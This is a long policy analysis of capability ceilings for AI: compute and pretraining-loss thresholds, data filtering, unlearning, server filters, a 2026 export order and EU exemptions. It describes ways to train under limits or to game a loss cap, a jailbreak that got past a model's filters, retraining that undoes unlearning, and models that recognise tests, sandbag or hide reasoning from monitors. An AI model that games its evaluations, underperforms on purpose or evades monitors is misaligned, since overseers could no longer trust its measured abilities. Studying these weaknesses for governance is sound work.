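Kumar and Manning also tested a moving threshold that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. It would cover a median of 14 to 16 models a year through 2028, a steady load for a small agency. But a model trained with 10²⁶ operations would no longer be covered once somebody trained one with more than 10²⁷, even though it would be as dangerous as before. A moving threshold therefore suits a regulator looking for new dangers, but it is a poor basis for deciding that an older model has become safe.

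### Four ways to train under the line

A developer can also use less compute on purpose. Pistillo and Villalobos describe four techniques for doing so and check each against the AI Act, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. President Trump has since revoked the order, and SB 53 has replaced the bill.

The simplest way around a compute limit is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new data. If a developer trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and then fine-tunes it with another 4 × 10²⁵, the total is above 10²⁶, but neither stage is. The executive order did not specify whether to add them up. The EU counts all the compute that goes into enhancing a model before its release, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. California's SB 53 also includes fine-tuning and reinforcement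 learning, so lawmakers have mostly closed this loophole.

Counting all fine-tuning towards a compute limit would catch too many people. Fine-tuning usually takes less than 1 per cent of the original compute, and the model-sharing site Hugging Face lists more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone. Pistillo and Villalobos propose to count fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15 per cent of the original compute. They cite earlier experiments in which about 14 per cent more compute improved a model's predictions by 2 per cent, roughly the smallest gain that stands out from random variation. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines are more lenient. Under them, a company that modifies somebody else's model normally becomes responsible for it as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute.

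Model reuse, which includes distillation and similar methods for agents trained by reinforcement learning, saves more compute. Pistillo and Villalobos cite Orca, a small model that learned from OpenAI's models and needed about a tenth of the compute used to train ChatGPT. They also cite a study in which agents that learned from trained teachers needed about a tenth of the steps to match agents trained from scratch. A developer could train a powerful teacher, never release it, and sell the student, which would fall under the limit.

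Pistillo and Villalobos suggest applying the heavier rules to any model distilled from a teacher model above the compute threshold, or lowering the threshold tenfold for reused models. The EU AI Act already partly covers distillation, because the compute a teacher uses to generate training examples seems to count as synthetic data generation. But they find that the Act does not address the far larger amount of compute used to train the teacher. A rule based on the teacher's compute would be hard to apply when the teacher belongs to another company, which may not know that its model is being distilled.

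In model expansion, a developer adds untrained parts to a trained model and continues training, to use less compute than training the larger model from scratch would take. Reported savings range from 20 to 76 per cent. At 76 per cent, a model that would otherwise take 4 × 10²⁵ operations takes 9.6 × 10²⁴, just under the EU threshold of 10²⁵.

Finally, a developer can use more compute each time somebody uses the model, for example by having it produce many answers and pick the best, or reason for longer. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times as much compute per request makes up for using about 100 times less in training. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations could then perform like one trained with 10²⁶. In mathematics and coding, even more compute per request can make up for using up to 1,000 to 10,000 times less in training. None of the laws they examined counts the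 compute used to answer requests.

These estimates are rough because they come from experiments designed for other purposes. The largest saving from model expansion, a factor of four, equals about nine months of ordinary efficiency gains at Ho and colleagues' rate. The saving from reuse equals about 15 months, and that from extra compute at the time of use about two and a half years.

Pistillo and Villalobos think the problem may be limited because extra compute at the time of use is expensive for a service with millions of users. But that expense would hardly stop someone who needs only a few answers. A person looking for one flaw in a bank's software, or one step in making a pathogen, can pay a thousand times the normal price for a single response. The expense therefore gives the least protection in the cases the heavier rules are mainly meant for.

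### A first filter, or rules for companies

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute thresholds while accepting that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk. They argued that compute is the only available measure that is related to capability, can be estimated by a developer before training, and can be checked by outsiders, for instance through the company that rents out the chips. They wanted regulators to use it only as an initial filter. A model above the threshold would get closer scrutiny, including capability tests, and the results would determine what its developer had to do next.

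The defence of compute thresholds as a first filter suits the EU's presumption, because a provider can contest it and the Commission can examine models below the threshold. It suits the American laws less well, because they exclude everyone below the threshold without further review. Sending a harmless model to the next stage creates some paperwork, but missing a dangerous one defeats the purpose of the filter. The efficiency gains and three of the four techniques cause more dangerous models to be missed, and no filter based on compute alone can correct this.

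*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025) argues that lawmakers should regulate the few companies at the frontier rather than individual models, and base the trigger on something like a company's spending on AI research and development. Much of the risk comes from how a company behaves as a whole, including how it guards its secrets and uses new models internally before release. Rules tied to one model's training run are a clumsy way to regulate that behavior. A spending threshold would also exempt universities and startups, whatever the size of a particular run.

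A company's size is much harder to reduce than a training run's. None of the four techniques would help a business that spends billions a year on research avoid a limit based on company size. Splitting into smaller firms would also gain it little if the law counted affiliated firms together, as California's revenue test does. Spending is a better measure than revenue, because a revenue test would not cover a laboratory that has raised billions but sells nothing yet.

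The weakness of company-based rules is that they can miss small companies. On the estimates above, an ability that costs $100 million today will cost about $3 million in two years, and a company of twenty people could then have it without coming near any spending threshold. A supporter could answer that the largest companies will reach each new danger first, giving governments those two years to prepare, which is reasonable if governments use the time. Company-based rules also largely give up the bargain between limits and oversight, because a large company could not earn lighter rules by building a weaker model.

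### Pretraining loss as a measure of ability

A line on compute measures what a developer puts into a model. In November 2026 Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed measuring part of what comes out, namely how well the model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. Its pretraining loss on a passage of n tokens is

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

where each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 90 per cent has a loss of 0.11, and one that gives each of them 50 per cent has a loss of 0.69. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. It is 2 in the 50 per cent case, which means that the model is as unsure as somebody choosing between two equally likely tokens.

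OpenAI measured a loss of 0.904 for GPT-4o and 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026. A model it had not released was at 0.732. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 but admits he does not know what they will be.

He therefore proposed "common limits". *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the proposal at length. Developers would agree not to train models below a certain loss, considered together with other measurements, until they could understand and monitor their models well enough to meet a specific milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Developers would then set the next limit and milestone. Like the physicist Anthony Aguirre's proposed cap on training compute, this would stop development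 at a threshold, whereas the laws only add duties at that point.

Pretraining loss has some advantages as the measure for such a limit. Unlike compute, it reflects better algorithms, so the sixfold yearly gain from them does not erode the limit. It also still distinguishes between models, while ordinary tests of ability stop doing so once models get nearly every question right. A developer can measure loss before reinforcement learning begins, and so before the model has learned to act on its abilities.

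### How soon a limit would matter

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) of METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's loss figures for released models since GPT-3.5 in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster.

Starting from the unreleased model's 0.732, OpenAI would reach a limit of 0.70 in about ten weeks at the new rate and about a year and a half at the old one. Developers would have to agree on a limit, a test and a milestone before then, and at the new rate they would have almost no time to do so.

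Whether the new rate will last depends on its cause. In the LessWrong post *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, solved the problem in early 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing power in a few months. Progress from such a catch-up should slow once it is complete. If AI systems are speeding up the research itself, as Pachocki expects them to, the new rate may last.

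The measurements may also be at fault. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the bend is an artefact, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Mowshowitz doubts it but notes that OpenAI had only a small amount of text to test on. Broader scores of ability have not bent in the same way. METR has hypothesised that models differ in how well they use additional output, which could explain the gap between perplexity and those scores, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's note on this had less review than its usual reports.

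### Comparing one laboratory with another

Loss is an average per token, and each company divides text into tokens in its own way. Suppose two models predict a 400-character passage equally well, each with a total loss of 90. One company splits the passage into 100 tokens, so its loss per token is 0.90. The other splits it into 130, so its loss per token is 0.69. If no company's loss were allowed to fall below 0.70, the second company would already have to stop, while the first could continue for years at the old rate of progress.

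The problem is real, because Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, according to Davidmanheim. Its models would therefore look closer to any fixed limit than they are. He thought a company proposing a common rule in good faith should not leave its rivals to explain why the rule needs adjusting to be fair. OpenAI staff replied that they had not made a specific proposal and that the adjustment was easy.

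Dividing by characters is easy and gives 90 / 400 = 0.225 for both models in the example. The companies would also have to use the same text, since OpenAI measures loss on its own code. Anthropic's published figures, which run from 0.313 for the first Claude model to 0.225 for its latest internal one, can't meaningfully be compared with OpenAI's 0.732. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think that a reasonable third party could put together a shared test fairly easily.

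The text would have to stay secret, as with any test, but a company under a cap on loss would gain by making its model look worse than it is, rather than better as on an ordinary benchmark.

### Making a good model look bad

Developers can easily make a model look less capable than it is. Larsen and colleagues imagine an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. It gives any token containing a Z a probability of zero, and since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, a single Z in the test text makes its loss infinite. The model would comply with any capability cap based on pretraining loss. An auditor would notice this trick immediately, but others are harder to detect.

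According to 机器之心, Kaplan lists several ways to get around a limit on pretraining loss. A developer could change how quickly the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, add goals besides predicting the next token, or let the format of the test drift away from that of the training data. Each makes the loss worse but may leave the model just as capable after reinforcement learning. Some of these are ordinary engineering choices, so a developer could make them without intending to cheat, and the cap only changes which choice is convenient.

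Kaplan points out that customers don't buy a model for its pretraining loss, so a laboratory can deliberately worsen that figure and lose almost no sales. When Honda cut the power of its 110 cc moped to qualify for the easier licence, riders got a weaker moped, but a laboratory that worsens its loss can sell a model as strong as before. A laboratory that wanted to look weak on a test of the finished model's abilities would have to sell a worse product or lie about it, and auditors can detect lies more easily than they can judge the reasons for design choices.

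Larsen and colleagues agree that loss is easy to game and want technical auditors to read the training code and data. Auditors could also train a suspicious model a little further to see whether hidden ability comes back. But Larsen and colleagues doubt that anyone can always say what counts as gaming, for instance when a company switches to predicting several tokens at once. They still favour the proposal, since companies have no standard now and could revise a poor one over time. They also point out that Pachocki does not name anyone to judge whether a company has complied.

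### Equal loss, unequal ability

Kaplan's second objection is that models with the same loss can differ widely in ability after reinforcement learning. He published Anthropic's scores on its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. 机器之心 reports the scores alongside the loss figures.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
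| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. As Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's chart, the company's pretraining hardly improved from GPT-4 in 2023 to GPT-5.2 almost three years later, apart from the unusually large GPT-4.5. A cap at GPT-4's level would have allowed nearly all of the company's progress in those years.

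Over longer periods, lower loss does go with higher scores. Anthropic's latest internal model has both its lowest loss, 0.225, and its highest score, 186.3. The loss of a new pretrained model is therefore a useful warning of what the finished model may be able to do, and Kaplan himself calls it an excellent research tool. It works much less well as a limit, because companies that stop at the same loss can have models that differ widely in ability.

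### The push towards reinforcement learning

Kaplan also expects laboratories to respond to a cap on pretraining loss by applying far more reinforcement learning to smaller pretrained models, and perhaps by including some ordinary text prediction in that stage, where the cap would not count it. Nvidia made a similar substitution with the H20, whose fast memory made up for its slow arithmetic.

Kaplan argues that reinforcement learning is more dangerous than the pretraining it replaces. Anthropic runs reinforcement learning on thousands of simulated tasks, each with its own rule for awarding points. If a rule is flawed, the model may learn to collect points in unintended ways, and more training strengthens the habit. Pretraining has a single simple objective, which leaves less room for such mistakes. Kaplan says some recent incidents of misbehaviour were related to faulty tasks like these.

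As evidence he gave the scores of four Claude models in an automated test for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better. The smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19, followed by Sonnet 5.5 at 3.10, Opus 5.5 at 2.79 and the largest, Fable 5.2, at 2.67, so the models with stronger pretraining behaved better. He calls the result preliminary because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely of the four to recognise a test, and may have behaved well for that reason.

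The four models also entered the later stages of training at about the same time and differ mainly in how large and capable they were beforehand. Comparing them suggests that a stronger pretrained model is easier to align, but it doesn't show what happens when a developer gives a small model much more reinforcement learning, which is what Kaplan fears a cap would cause. Testing that would require training several copies of one pretrained model with different amounts of reinforcement learning.

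OpenAI also has evidence for its side. It found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Kaplan accepts this and adds that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning when asked to, but he argues that better pretraining also produces better monitors. Whether monitors will improve as fast as the models they watch is an open question, and the two companies disagree about it more than about any of the figures.

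Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce an AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers. Such a system could then build stronger successors despite the cap. If they are right, a limit on loss would slow the laboratories only for a while, and a lasting slowdown would need other limits too.

Any cap of this kind also leaves companies free to look for better training methods while they wait, as Lorica notes from Anthropic's reply. They would save those methods and could recover much of the delayed progress as soon as the limit rose, or a rival could steal the methods and use them immediately. Larsen and colleagues still see the delay as useful because it would give the industry more time to prepare, but they would prefer to limit research on pretraining methods as well. Zach Stein-Perlman,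 commenting on Davidmanheim's post, argued that restricting the models a company may create is the wrong approach. He would rather cap computing power for AI research or make companies wait before they use a new model.

Anthropic's plan would keep loss as an early warning and add tests of the finished model, tests of whether the model can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like that of employees, so that they could test models before release. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have promised this access.

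Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has also suggested a cooling-off period, in which a company would wait a number of days before using a newly trained model for research on AI capabilities. A waiting period does not rely on a proxy for ability, so a developer has no figure to manipulate. But it needs a clear starting point, and a company that keeps training its models in small steps would have some choice about when to call one finished.

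## AI models trained to lack a dangerous ability

Limits on compute and pretraining loss restrict all of a model's abilities, both harmless and dangerous. A more selective ceiling would leave a model good at chemistry homework and programming but unable to help anyone make a pathogen or break into a network.

Developers can try to stop a model from helping with dangerous tasks in three ways. They can filter material on the dangerous subject out of the training data. They can let the model learn the subject and then train the knowledge away, which researchers call unlearning. Or they can leave the ability in the model and run filters on their own servers to block dangerous requests and answers. All three methods may produce the same useless reply to a question about pathogens, but the work needed to get a useful one varies widely.

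| Approach | Where the limit sits | What somebody holding the weights must do to get the ability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filtered training data | In what the model never learned | Teach the model, which takes suitable text |
| Unlearning | In the weights, on top of an ability that is mostly still there | Usually a short spell of further training |
| Filters on a server | In separate software that the developer runs | Nothing, because the weights do not include the filters |

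### Models that never read about biological threats

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several small language models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without material related to biological weapons. As a proxy for the dangerous knowledge, the removed documents and the test questions covered subjects such as virology and laboratory techniques, which are relevant to weapons but fairly harmless in themselves.

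The team's filter first checked each document against a list of technical terms. Documents containing at least two of them went to a second program, which classified them as on or off the unwanted subject. More than nine in ten documents had fewer than two terms and needed no second check, and filtering took less than 1 per cent as much computing as training. For most of the training text, the team skipped the second program and dropped every document that the word list caught, which was 8.4 per cent of the collection. Each model had 6.9 billion weights, about a hundredth as many as DeepSeek's V3, and was trained on 550 billion tokens.

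The filtered models' ignorance was hard to measure because a model can do well on the standard test without knowing the subject. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25 per cent, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent. The team discarded the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version in which the model rated each answer separately, so it could not compare them. On that version the filtered models did no better than chance.

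The team found no loss of general skill on tests of law, history, reading and everyday physical reasoning. This is encouraging but not conclusive. The filter drops a twelfth of all documents, so it must discard plenty of ordinary medicine and biology, and the team accepts that standard tests may miss some of the effects.

### How long the ignorance lasts

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on relevant text. The models were still resistant to relearning it after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Earlier safeguards for open models had failed within several hundred steps or fewer.

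This is a large improvement, but the effort was small in absolute terms. The extra text was about 1/1,800 of what the models had already been trained on. The training took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost about $70 at the $2 per chip-hour used in DeepSeek's figures. The team concedes that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands.

The researchers think that good text is harder to obtain than computing power. The data set they borrowed cost more than $200,000 to make, including its test questions, and it leaves out the most dangerous material. Anyone who wanted that material would need experts to write it. The ceiling is therefore most effective against someone who has computers but no biologists, who is also the person a capable model would help most. It would do little to stop a government weapons programme that already employs such experts.

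A filtered model can still use facts supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had another AI model write 1,000 questions that were hard for a non-expert but easy for anyone who had just read the abstract of the right paper. With the abstract in the prompt, the filtered models did well. An agent with a search tool could find such abstracts itself. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a person could then use the search tool directly, so the model would add little. This is fair for a small model that mostly looks things up, but less reassuring for today's strongest models, which are useful because they can combine scattered facts and work out the next step.

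This weakness could be an advantage when a developer runs the model on its own servers. The developer could offer everyone the same filtered model and connect it to a library of sensitive papers only for vetted scientists.

Filtering also seems to work better on facts than on behavior. Two other teams filtered toxic and harmful text out of training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into bad answers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small set of documents, which a filter can find, while a tendency such as rudeness needs no precise knowledge. Hacking ability may also be hard to filter out, because finding and fixing bugs requires much of the skill needed to exploit them.

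### Training an ability away

Unlearning is cheaper than filtering because the developer does not have to train a new model from scratch. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, one of the strongest unlearning methods, which disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous topics while trying to leave the rest intact. Circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering under ordinary questioning. But its effect faded rapidly when the team trained the model further on harmless text unrelated to biology, while the filtered models still lacked the dangerous knowledge. A law firm that trained a circuit-broken model on its own documents could undo the safeguard without knowing it.

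A likely reason, according to an earlier paper by Jain and colleagues, is that later training tends to put a thin "wrapper" over what a model already knows, and a little more training can remove it. In this respect, unlearning resembles the firmware that hid most of the detail in FLIR's cheapest camera.

Circuit breaking helped a model trained on filtered data, because it made the model worse at using facts in the prompt. But no defence the team tested withstood further training combined with facts supplied in the prompt. The team also trained models on deliberately false biology documents. This gave no benefit beyond filtering and often raised the models' scores, perhaps because the documents still taught them enough about the subject to guess well.

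These results cover a single subject and come from small models without chat training, which were weaker than other open models of their size. A model a hundred times larger might infer more of the missing knowledge from the remaining training text, so the durability figures may not apply to it.

### Hacking skills in Claude Opus

ITPro reports that while training Claude Opus 4.7, a commercial model released in April 2026, Anthropic "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" its skill at cyberattacks. The model had about the same hacking skill as its predecessor, Opus 4.6, although its general ability had improved, according to *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary by Mowshowitz. This is consistent with a partly successful effort, but outsiders cannot tell how much the effort achieved without an otherwise identical model trained in the ordinary way.

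Anthropic took the milder step of not deliberately training Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, on cybersecurity tasks, according to the model's *System Card* (2026). SecurityWeek reports that the company presents the model's weakness at writing exploits, programs that turn a software flaw into a break-in, as deliberate. The table compares Opus 5 with its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and with Mythos 5, Anthropic's strongest hacking model at the time. Anthropic switched off its safeguards for these tests.

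| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Working exploits for known Firefox flaws, in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| Complete exploits for flaws in V8, part of the Chrome browser | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| Share of open-source targets in which it found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| Complete exploits on those targets | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Success rate in simulated multi-stage attacks | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47% |

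Opus 5 is weaker than Mythos 5 in every row, most clearly at finishing an exploit. But it produced six times as many working Firefox exploits as Opus 4.8, even though it had no targeted training, and Anthropic attributes gains like this to general improvement. Leaving out that training may have slowed the skill's growth, but it did not set a ceiling. A rule that gave lighter treatment to models not trained for cyberattacks would have covered Opus 5.

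The gap also depends on the test. In tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which Anthropic reprints, an early version of Opus 5 performed similarly to Mythos 5 at attacking simulated networks. It took over one company network in eight of ten attempts and reached step 22 of 23 in a harder one that no model had completed. The institute warns that its networks are small and that nobody is defending them.

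### Claude Fable and Claude Mythos

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, released on 9 June 2026, have the same weights. Fable 5 is on general sale with filters that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has some of those filters lifted and is available only to vetted organisations. Anthropic kept this arrangement for the 5.1 versions, according to its *System Card* (2026), and its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page offers that model only to organisations that pass the company's verification.

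When the filters catch a request to Fable 5, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Anthropic estimated at launch that this would happen in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. As a result, Anthropic found that Fable 5 scored about as well as Mythos 5 on most subjects and about as well as Opus 4.8 on the blocked ones. In principle, this limits customers to the older model's ability in blocked subjects, but the full ability remains in the weights, and someone who stole them would have it.

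Opus 5 has nearly the same filters, and its version works in two stages. A detector reads the model's internal activity on every request and passes anything suspicious to a second model, which helps decide whether to block it. Anthropic also sets the filters to block some requests that are probably harmless, so a trick that gets slightly past them should still yield something harmless, just as a drone designed to weigh 240 g can gain a few grams without crossing the 250 g limit.

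Amazon researchers soon found such a trick, which got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic argues in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that this revealed no special ability, since Opus 4.8 and two other companies' models could find the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration. By 30 June it had trained a new filter that stops the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though the filter also interrupts ordinary programming more often. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely immune to such tricks.

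### The export order of June 2026

Fable 5's filters did not lead the US government to regulate it more lightly. On 12 June, the Commerce Department required a licence for any foreign national to access "Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model" (quoted in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*). *Turing Police* (Pesce, 2026) describes the government's action as export controls on Fable 5, but the order also covered Mythos 5.

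The order applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says its other models stayed available. Users therefore kept access to Opus 4.8, which lacked the ability, but lost access to Fable 5, which had the ability but used a filter to block it.

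A second letter on 26 June allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5. It left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). For four days, approved customers could lawfully use Mythos 5, the version with fewer filters, but no customer could lawfully use Fable 5, the version with more. Officials evidently trusted a short list of known users more than they trusted a filter to handle hundreds of millions of unknown ones, which was reasonable while the filter was in dispute.

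On 30 June the department dropped the licence requirement for both models but kept the right to bring the controls back. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that the department's letter cited Anthropic's promises to look for and report security risks and to work with the government on future releases. Anthropic earned relief mainly by promising to act in certain ways, as a licence holder does.

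### Why a low test score is not a ceiling

Anthropic's case for Fable 5 depended on what weaker models could do, and a regulator would need tests to check such a claim. A test shows what a model did on one occasion, with one set of instructions and tools. A model that passes has the ability, but a model that fails may still have it, because the testers may not have found the way to bring it out.

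Small changes in instructions can affect how well a model performs. In the V8 test, Anthropic let Opus 5 work until it stopped on its own, and it reached an average of 9.62 of the 16 stages leading to a full exploit. When the testing software told it to keep trying, the average rose to 10.14. The UK AI Security Institute likewise expects that a larger token budget would improve results on its simulated networks. A criminal with money and patience can also tell a model to keep trying and give it more tokens.

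Tools and combinations of models also add capability. Pesce suggests that Gemma 4, a small Google model meant for devices such as phones, could come close to a much stronger model if somebody built the right software around it, but he offers no test of this. He has better evidence from a service called Fusion, which pooled Fable 5 with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and reported better results than Fable 5 achieved alone. He concludes that any tiers regulators draw between models will be unstable. That seems right for tiers based on testing models one at a time, though a regulator could also test the common combinations.

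A model may also behave differently because it suspects a test. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote much more often than an earlier OpenAI model that it might be under evaluation, according to Transformer, and the outside evaluator Apollo Research concluded that this weakened its own tests. Anthropic also found Opus 5 unusually alert to being tested, though less so than some other recent models. These tests measured behavior, and a model that suspects such a test might act better than usual. In a test of dangerous ability, a suspicious model might instead do worse than it could.

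A model could also hold back on purpose. If it can solve 60 of 100 test problems but fails half of those because it objects to the work, the testers would report a score of 30 instead of 60.

Developers train models to refuse to help make weapons, so the abilities a ceiling is meant to cover may be the hardest to measure. Developers can guard against this by testing a version without the safeguards, as Anthropic did when it checked whether Opus 5 could run an online influence campaign by itself. Anthropic saw no deliberate underperformance when it monitored Opus 5, but monitoring might miss underperformance that a model hid well.

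Retraining a model is a stronger test than questioning it. If testers train the model on the missing subject and its score jumps after a few steps, it probably had the ability all along. If the score hardly moves after thousands of steps, the model probably never had it. O'Brien and colleagues cite several earlier papers that make this argument, and their own filtered models do far better on this test than models that went through unlearning. A developer seeking lighter rules could report how much retraining its model withstood, such as 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, and another laboratory could try to reproduce the result.

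### Weights on a server and weights in the open

When a developer publishes a model's weights, the filters on its server are not included. If Anthropic published the weights of Fable 5, it would also be publishing Mythos 5, because the two have the same weights. Unlearning changes the weights themselves, so it is included, but anyone who has the weights can gradually undo it. Removing dangerous material from the training data gives an open model the best chance of a lasting ceiling, because the holder would have to teach it the missing knowledge.

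A developer that controls the servers running its model can correct problems much faster. Anthropic received the export order at 5:21 p.m. and began shutting off both models the same day. Less than three weeks later, every customer who returned to Fable 5 got the new filter. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes that nobody can practically contain an open-weight model once it is public.

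That control also lets a company loosen the limit whenever it likes. Anthropic allows every Opus 5 user to search source code for flaws, which Fable 5 had blocked, and removes further blocks for security professionals who apply. Both changes have a good reason, since people who fix software need to find its flaws. But if a regulator had granted lighter rules because of the original filters, the company would have to tell the regulator about each change, as with DJI's no-fly zones.

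The two kinds of access also differ legally. Someone who downloads weights has the whole model, while someone who uses a server only sends questions and receives answers. The Harvard Law Review essay considers it a stretch to call that an export. According to Mayer Brown, the Commerce Department had itself long advised cloud companies that remote access was not an export. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the June order. If the courts decide that remote access is not an export, the government will need Congress to give it power over remote access, even though that is the kind it can most easily switch off.

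Open models also limit how long any ceiling on a closed model stays useful. O'Brien and colleagues estimated that open models were only six to twelve months behind the best closed ones in 2025. An ability that a company blocks on its servers this year could therefore appear next year, without the block, in a model that anyone can download, unless the makers of open models filter their training data too.

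Current rules would rarely cover someone who restores such an ability. The European Commission's guidelines normally treat someone who modifies a model as a provider only if the modification uses more than a set amount of compute. The retraining in *Deep Ignorance* used about a 600th of that amount, so someone could use hundreds of times as much compute and still have no obligations to the regulator.

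## Lighter rules for AI that is narrow, passive or weak

A model trained on filtered text lacks knowledge of one dangerous subject but keeps its other abilities. Some laws and proposals set lighter rules for AI with broader limits, meaning it does one small task, takes no action without a person, or performs worse than a human expert. The EU has already written such an exemption into law.

### The EU's exemption for narrow tasks

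The EU AI Act places heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. It lists sensitive areas, such as recruitment, education, credit and policing, and counts AI meant for certain uses in them as high-risk. Article 6 then exempts a system that poses no significant risk to people's health, safety or rights, for instance because it does not materially influence a decision. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows four conditions, any one of which is enough. A recruitment office might meet them like this:

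| Condition in the Act | Possible example in recruitment |
| --- | --- |
| A narrow procedural task | Sorting applications by the job applied for |
| Improving the result of finished human work | Polishing a rejection letter that a recruiter has written |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Flagging marks that differ from the office's usual ones |
| Preparing for an assessment | Translating a candidate's certificates |

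A system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of these conditions. EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting their performance at work. The sorting program would lose its exemption if it also ranked the applicants. Flagging unusual marks could arguably count as profiling too, if the program judged individual recruiters' work.

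The provider (the company that supplies the system) decides whether the exemption applies. It must write down its assessment before selling the system, register the system, and show the assessment to the authorities on request. Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation (2025/0359)* (2026) lists the registration duty among the EU's 2026 changes, but the amended Article 6 still contains the duty.

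The exemption sets no limit on capability, because it depends on what the provider intends the system to do. A company could use one of the strongest models on the market to sort applications and still qualify. This is reasonable if the harm comes from unfair decisions about people, because even a very capable sorter does little damage if it influences no decision. It would be a poor rule for dangers that come from the model itself, but the Act covers those separately through its compute threshold.

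### What the EU changed in 2026

The Act also counts AI as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that needs an outside safety check, such as a lift. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July, narrowed the term "safety component". A component now has a safety function if its intended purpose, "as determined by the provider", is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI used only for convenience, efficiency or user assistance does not count.

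On its own, that wording would let a maker relabel a safety feature as a convenience. The amended Article 6 therefore also counts any AI whose failure would endanger health and safety as a safety component. Because this test depends on the effects of failure, a maker cannot change the result by describing the system differently.

The same amendments took machinery out of the high-risk rules that apply directly, and the Commission has until August 2028 to write AI safeguards into the separate rules for machinery. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) describe a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes, so the emergency brake never engages. They warn that any further narrowing of "safety component" could take AI-supported braking out of the high-risk category. Under the current text, the failure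 test should still catch such a brake in products that the high-risk rules cover, so their warning is mainly about future amendments.

Nobody yet knows how many providers will claim the narrow-task exemption. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the deadlines for high-risk systems have moved to 2027 and 2028, so the duties that the exemption removes have not started. The Commission can add or change the exemption's conditions if reliable evidence shows that harmless systems are being treated as high-risk, and it must delete a condition if such evidence shows that this is necessary to protect people.

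### Fewer checks as safe cases accumulate

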